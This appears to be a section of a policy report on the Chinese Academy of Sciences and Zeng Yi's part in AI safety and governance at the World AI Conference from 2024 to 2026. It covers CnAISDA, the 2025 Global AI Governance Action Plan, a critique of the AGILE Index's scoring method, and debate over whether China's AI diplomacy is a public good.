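Zeng announced the Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024, a month before he introduced it at WAIC. He explained his reasons most clearly in an essay from that September, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024). He argued that developers mostly react to risks they already know about, and that China needed laboratories and evaluation centres to study how models work and anticipate failures. A network would connect government, industry and universities.

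Zeng also gave a speech at the UN that month, with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. This is a literal translation of the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was not launched until February 2025. Singer and colleagues describe the months in between as a period of rumours, when several groups seemed to be bidding to become China's institute. Zeng clearly knew of the plan early, but it's uncertain whether his network was a forerunner of CnAISDA or a rival to it.

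At the forum, he proposed a central UN office similar to the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. The September essay argues more broadly that the UN should be the main channel because AI systems are interconnected, no country can guarantee that its own are safe, and many existing arrangements exclude some countries.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argued on the same panel for "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". He thought national leaders would struggle to agree on AI safety right away, so technical and policy experts in China and the United States should start by comparing best practices. Each country could use what it learned, and a high-level agreement might follow.

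Sheehan's approach is the more practical first step. The EU's office can enforce rules because member states had already agreed on a law, whereas a UN office would need the agreement that Sheehan considered difficult. Even the official dialogue between the two countries was proving awkward. At the same forum, Carnegie's president and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University both acknowledged that the governments might have had different expectations of it. But working in parallel binds nobody and does little for countries not involved, and Zeng's case is strongest on these points.

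Events since then have mostly followed Sheehan's approach. CnAISDA made its debut alongside a summit in Paris, outside the UN system. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but this is much weaker than an office with its own powers. The two approaches may still be combined. Alvin Wang Graylin (Graylin and colleagues) found that several people he spoke to around WAIC 2026 supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and possibly linked to the UN.

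### Other years

Zeng's 2024 appearance at WAIC is the only one with a clear account of what he said. He is not known to have given a safety talk at the 2023 conference, and it is unclear whether he or other Academy researchers spoke about safety at the conferences from 2018 to 2022.

The evidence for 2025 is limited. Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*, a short summary of a press report on that year's WAIC, mentions that Zeng wanted AI safety organisations in different countries to cooperate. He may have said this in an interview, and no talk or panel is confirmed. Concordia AI's long review of safety at the 2025 event doesn't mention him. He was still speaking on the subject elsewhere, including in a November lecture at Peking University, *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, which Yenching Academy (2025) hosted.

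Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' collection, writes that researchers associated with Beijing-AISI took part in workshops and policy discussions at WAIC in 2026, but he names no talk by Zeng. The clearest comments on safety from the Academy's other researchers that year came in He Yuan's presentation of the nuclear energy plan and were about engineering.

### The Academy among China's safety institutions

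Safety was a regular but fairly small part of WAIC's programme. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when there were more than 100 smaller forums. The topic gained status on 26 July 2025, when CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety. It was the first of WAIC's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety.

The Academy has a formal link to CnAISDA through its Institute of Automation. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the Institute of Automation among CnAISDA's founders, along with Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. CnAISDA is a coalition that mainly represents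 China in international discussions. It doesn't appear to test models itself, although some of its members do. An official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed at the plenary that the coalition had the government's support.

Singer and colleagues include Zeng among the notable figures who helped to build CnAISDA, but they place its centre at Tsinghua, which supplies its address, phone number and many of its experts. The Academy was not prominent at the plenary either. CAICT led the release of voluntary safety commitments for companies, together with Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and an industry research centre, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. Twenty-two companies had signed, promising among other things to test their models and assess the risk of misuse, but the text doesn't define the most serious risks.

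The table compares the most visible safety and governance activities of four CnAISDA members at WAIC.

| Institution | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng's talk and panel at Concordia AI's forum | No confirmed safety talk | Researchers linked to Beijing-AISI joined discussions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Closing speech and three other speakers at the same forum | Co-organised the science plenary; released a risk framework and tests of 18 models | Director's talk on evaluating models |
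| Tsinghua University | Two speakers at the same forum | Speakers at the safety plenary; its own governance forum | Its own governance forum; co-hosted CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue |
| CAICT | Talk on its safety benchmark | Led the release of the company commitments | Joined workshops and discussions |

Much of the 2024 and 2025 record comes from Concordia AI, which wrote the 2025 risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory and so may have paid that laboratory more attention. But that would not explain such a large gap. Tsinghua alone drew more than 300 people to its 2026 forum, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

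The Academy probably influences AI safety more through Zeng's research than through the conference. In Triolo's view, the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for testing advanced models, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for. Zeng's group has developed ForesightSafety Bench, which covers risks from autonomous agents, robots and AI for science, including existential ones. The Academy's own ScienceOne would be an obvious candidate for such tests.

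### Safety at the 2026 conference

The safety discussions in 2026 dealt more with specific risks and how to measure them. At CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue on 18 July, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua identified three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He argued for open methods and shared standards, so that researchers in different countries could reproduce each other's evaluations. Participants at Concordia AI's forum discussed open-weight models and AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

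Xi Jinping also addressed safety in his opening speech. Triolo called this groundbreaking and took it as a sign that China's safety researchers were gaining influence. Graylin, who attended the same conference, was more sceptical. Chinese AI companies told him they treated safety mainly as complying with rules, and people close to the regulators said those rules were chiefly about controlling information. Loss of control, the danger Zeng has emphasised most, was still largely absent from the companies' priorities.

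## The Academy and the governance documents issued in Shanghai

WAIC has produced at least one statement on AI governance every year since 2024. The first, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, set out general principles. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued on 26 July 2025, made more specific proposals. Two narrower action plans and a new intergovernmental organisation followed in July 2026. The Academy is linked to these documents as a co-host of the conference, and some of its research covers the same topics. The official texts and reports do not credit it with writing any of the documents, though they are vague about who did.

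### What the Action Plan proposes

The conference itself published the plan, according to the full text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls AI an "international public good" and makes 13 points, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Points 1 to 4 and point 7 are about development. They call for more innovation, wider use of AI in industry, new data centres and power supplies, and common standards for energy and water use.
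- Points 5 and 6 are about shared resources, mainly open-source software and high-quality data.
- Points 8 to 10 cover technical standards, the use of AI in public services, and safety.
- Points 11 to 13 are about international cooperation. They make the UN the main channel, promise help for developing countries and encourage companies and researchers to talk across borders.

Under point 10, which contains most of the safety proposals, countries should assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into categories and tiers, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They should also spend more on research, including on how to make AI easier to interpret, and explore ways to trace AI services so that people can't misuse them unnoticed.

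Several other points in the plan include safety measures. Point 9 calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as healthcare. Point 5 proposes a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Point 12 suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country might not need the same test in another. The plan lists this as help for developing countries, which makes some sense, since few of them could afford a large testing institute.

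The plan sets no deadlines, budget or red lines, and no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for verifiable red lines at a separate dialogue in Shanghai that week.

Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect. The plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. Still, it clearly had official backing, since the Foreign Ministry posted the text and the premier spoke at the conference that day.

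### How closely the Academy was involved

The Academy is one of the conference's ten co-hosts, which gives it a definite but weak institutional link to the governance documents. China held a ministerial meeting at the conference with more than 30 countries and international organisations, but Concordia AI lists only the science minister, a vice foreign minister and the mayor of Shanghai as Chinese speakers.

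Zeng Yi may be a personal link. There is no evidence that he commented on a draft, though his seats on national committees for AI governance and science ethics and his role advising the UN would have given him opportunities to do so. His one reported view from around the 2025 conference, that safety organisations in different countries should cooperate, resembles point 10, but the similarity does not show that he was involved in the text.

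Point 11 calls for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Zeng had also argued for this in 2024, but it was already China's position. Yao Xu's Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) traces China's support for a UN-based AI institution to an official initiative of October 2023. Zeng's more distinctive ideas, such as his four red lines and the mutual adaptation of people and AI, don't appear in the plan. If he influenced it, he did so on points that many other Chinese experts would also have supported.

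The Academy's work overlaps more broadly with the substance of the plan. The Aocang corpus fits the call for high-quality data in point 6, and the open release of the ScienceOne team's model fits point 5. Researchers linked to the Academy also work on testing AI for dangerous abilities, which is part of point 10. However, the plan is so wide-ranging that almost any large Chinese research organisation could match some of its work to it. Aocang also came out a year after the plan, so it can't have been a reason for including data.

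None of this shows whether the Academy helped draft the plan, and the published text doesn't list its drafters.

### How the AGILE Index scores a country

The overlap is easiest to measure in the AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index), a country ranking led by Zeng. Its criteria cover several of the plan's recommendations, including those on technical standards, AI impact assessment, openness and participation in international governance. The Institute of Automation's centre for AI ethics and governance produces it with other institutes that Zeng heads, and a national science programme has funded both editions.

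*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators. The United States came first with 72.3 points, followed by China with 68.5 and Singapore with 66.4. *AGILE Index 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the ranking to 40 countries and used 43 indicators grouped into 17 dimensions. China rose to first and the United States fell to second.

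Both editions have the same four pillars. The first is how developed a country's AI is. The second, the governance environment, combines reported AI incidents with the general quality of government. The third covers instruments such as strategies, laws and standards. The fourth, effectiveness, includes public trust, the share of women among researchers, and the openness of models and data. The guiding principle is that a country's governance should keep up with its AI development.

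The 2024 edition illustrates the scoring with a count of important machine-learning systems. The United States had 255, Britain 54, Canada 48 and China 44, while three countries had none. The calculation starts with a standard formula:

$$\text{score} = 25 \times \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + 50$$

Here x is the country's count, μ is the average for all the countries and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary. China's score then develops as follows:

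1. With all 14 countries included, the average is 32.1 and the standard deviation is 67.0. China gets 54 points. The United States would get 133, which the method cuts to 100.
2. The researchers set the United States aside and repeat the calculation for the other 13. The average falls to 15, so China's 44 systems look much more impressive, and its score rises to 65. The researchers don't give the formula for this round, but their figures match a scale centred on 37.5 instead of 50.
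3. They average the result with a score for the number of systems relative to GDP, and combine data from several sources where they can. This gives the score for one indicator.
4. They average the four indicators for research and development, then adjust the results so that the average country gets 50. This is one of three dimensions in the first pillar.
5. The average of the three dimensions is the pillar score, and the average of the four pillars is the final score.

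China's highest pillar score was 82 for effectiveness, which was also the highest of any country. Its total score was 68.5, so it averaged about 64 on the other three pillars.

### Why the ranking depends on the indicators

The score also depends heavily on the method. China's 44 systems score 65 points on the index's scale, but they would score 54 after the first round alone and only 17 as a simple percentage of the American total. The researchers had a good reason for their choice, since the United States is so far ahead that simpler methods give most other countries similar scores. But the 65 alone does not show that the United States had nearly six times as many systems as China.

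The weights matter even more. The count of systems makes up only about 1% of the final score, before the adjustment in step 4. The number of reported AI incidents, with its ratio to GDP, makes up an eighth, because it is the only indicator in one of the second pillar's two dimensions. In the 2024 edition, the United States accounted for 67% of the incidents among the 14 countries and China for 9.3%. The databases depend on public reports, so a country where journalists can't report freely on AI failures may look safer than it is and get a higher score.

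No dimension in the effectiveness pillar measures whether a country's rules have reduced harm. The pillar does include public trust in AI, which helped China's score because more than three-quarters of Chinese survey respondents said they trusted AI, the highest share in the 2024 edition. Trust may be a sign of good governance, but people can also trust a technology because they know little about its failures.

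Definitions can also change between editions. The 2024 edition put the share of AI publications dealing with governance at 3% to 4%. The 2025 edition put it at about 14%, and at 10.4% for 2020. Later research can't explain the higher 2020 figure, so the difference must come mostly from how the team identified governance papers. The team had revised its keywords between the editions.

This makes the change at the top hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, such as the repeal of a 2023 executive order on safe AI. But legislation is one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars, so even a drop from 100 to 0 on it would lower the total by about 3.6 points, slightly less than the American lead in 2024. The 2025 appendix also lists the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force, which is hard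 to reconcile with this explanation. The new indicators, data and countries probably contributed to the change.

Other rankings produce different winners because they measure different things. Luxembourg comes first in the per-person view of Stanford University's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) includes five indicators on the work of civil society organisations, which AGILE doesn't measure separately. Unlike AGILE, it also deducts points from countries that use AI in ways it classifies as unacceptable. According to its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the deduction prevents a government from fully making up for documented misuse with good results elsewhere.

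The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reasonably defended the index, arguing that its value lies in revealing gaps, such as a strong strategy with weak enforcement, rather than in ranking countries. AGILE is useful for finding out whether a country has an AI strategy or a way of assessing AI's impact, and enough of its method is public for others to criticise it. But many of these indicators are yes-or-no questions, so a country could score full marks for having an assessment system that rarely catches anything.

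### Fudan University's index

The governance index released at WAIC in 2026 came from Fudan University, not the Academy. Fudan researchers presented it at a forum on 17 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*. The index covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The United States scored 77.5 and China 71.4, compared with an average of 39.3.

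Zeng's group and the Fudan researchers disagree about which country is ahead, although both teams are Chinese and both cover 40 places. In the Fudan index, China came first on inclusiveness, with 75.1 points. That dimension suits China's strengths, because countries earn points for releasing open-weight models and for helping developing countries build digital infrastructure. Both are reasonable criteria, but a team more concerned with independent courts or press freedom would have chosen others, and China would probably have scored lower.

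The Academy's work featured indirectly in the launch. In the full report, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance uses Zeng's index and Stanford's as its two main points of comparison, and describes Zeng's as a tool for diagnosing how mature a country's governance is.

### From the plan to the results of 2026

The first major result of this diplomacy was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the opening of the 2025 conference, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Its three stated goals were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinate governance. A vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design it. Concordia AI found the proposal too vague to judge at the time, but a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

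China also released two action plans on 17 July 2026. The ethics plan covers AI systems from development to use and calls for controls that match the level of risk. It encourages developers to share tools for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the plan with unnamed "relevant parties", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The ministry will work with international organisations to carry it out. The ministry's role partly answers Concordia AI's objection to the 2025 plan, because a ministry can now be held responsible for at least the ethics work.

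The other plan is about development and covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source software and training. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued it with other government departments, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The commission also released ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries.

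| Document | Who issued or led it | Is the Academy named? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | The conference | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | The conference | No |
| WAICO founding agreement, 2026 | 29 governments | No known role |
| Ethics action plan, 2026 | Industry ministry and "relevant parties" | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Development action plan, 2026 | Planning commission and other departments | Not in China Daily's report |

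The "relevant parties" behind the ethics plan could include the Academy. Its involvement is more plausible here than in the other documents because Zeng sits on a national subcommittee for AI ethics, but this is still a guess. As the documents have become more specific, ministries, which have the power to carry out the plans, have taken a more visible part.

### A public good or a Chinese interest

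Yao Xu's review of the Action Plan's first year makes the best case that China is providing a public good. Many developing countries lack computing power, models that work in their languages and a say in international rules. Free Chinese models can help with the language problem. A team in Uganda used Alibaba's Qwen to build Sunflower, a model for 31 Ugandan languages. By April 2026, China's weather agency had also deployed a natural-disaster early-warning system in seven countries.

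Yet the same review contains a good deal of evidence for a more self-interested reading. Yao Xu describes open-source models as a core advantage for Chinese companies expanding abroad, and expects infrastructure projects to bring the interests of China and developing countries closer together. Some of the examples are ordinary business, such as Tencent's investment of more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia and driverless trucks at a port in England, which is not a developing country. In economics, a public good is something that people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. A model that anyone can download comes close to this, but a paid cloud service doesn't.

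Parts of the 2025 plan would also suit China. Point 2 calls on countries to remove barriers to technology, which would help China because it faces American restrictions on advanced chips. The emphasis on national sovereignty protects smaller countries from pressure by larger ones, but it also protects China from outside criticism of how it governs AI at home. Concordia AI noted that the official account of the 2025 ministerial meeting gave more attention to narrowing AI divides than to safety. That would be expected if China was mainly trying to win support from developing countries.

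The two readings are compatible, since a government can help other countries and gain influence by doing so. For the recipients, being able to change supplier later matters more. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen as the basis of its model for Southeast Asian languages, and could presumably switch again. A government that moves its records to a Chinese company's cloud would find switching much harder. Yao Xu argues that Chinese projects shouldn't create new forms of dependence or require partners to cut ties with other suppliers, and accepts that some projects are still unproven. The Action Plan calls for interoperable infrastructure, which would make switching easier, but it doesn't rule out exclusive contracts.

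Yao Xu doesn't mention the Academy in the chapter on these projects. The Academy's own work could serve either purpose, since S1-Omni is free to download but some of Aocang's services will not be free.
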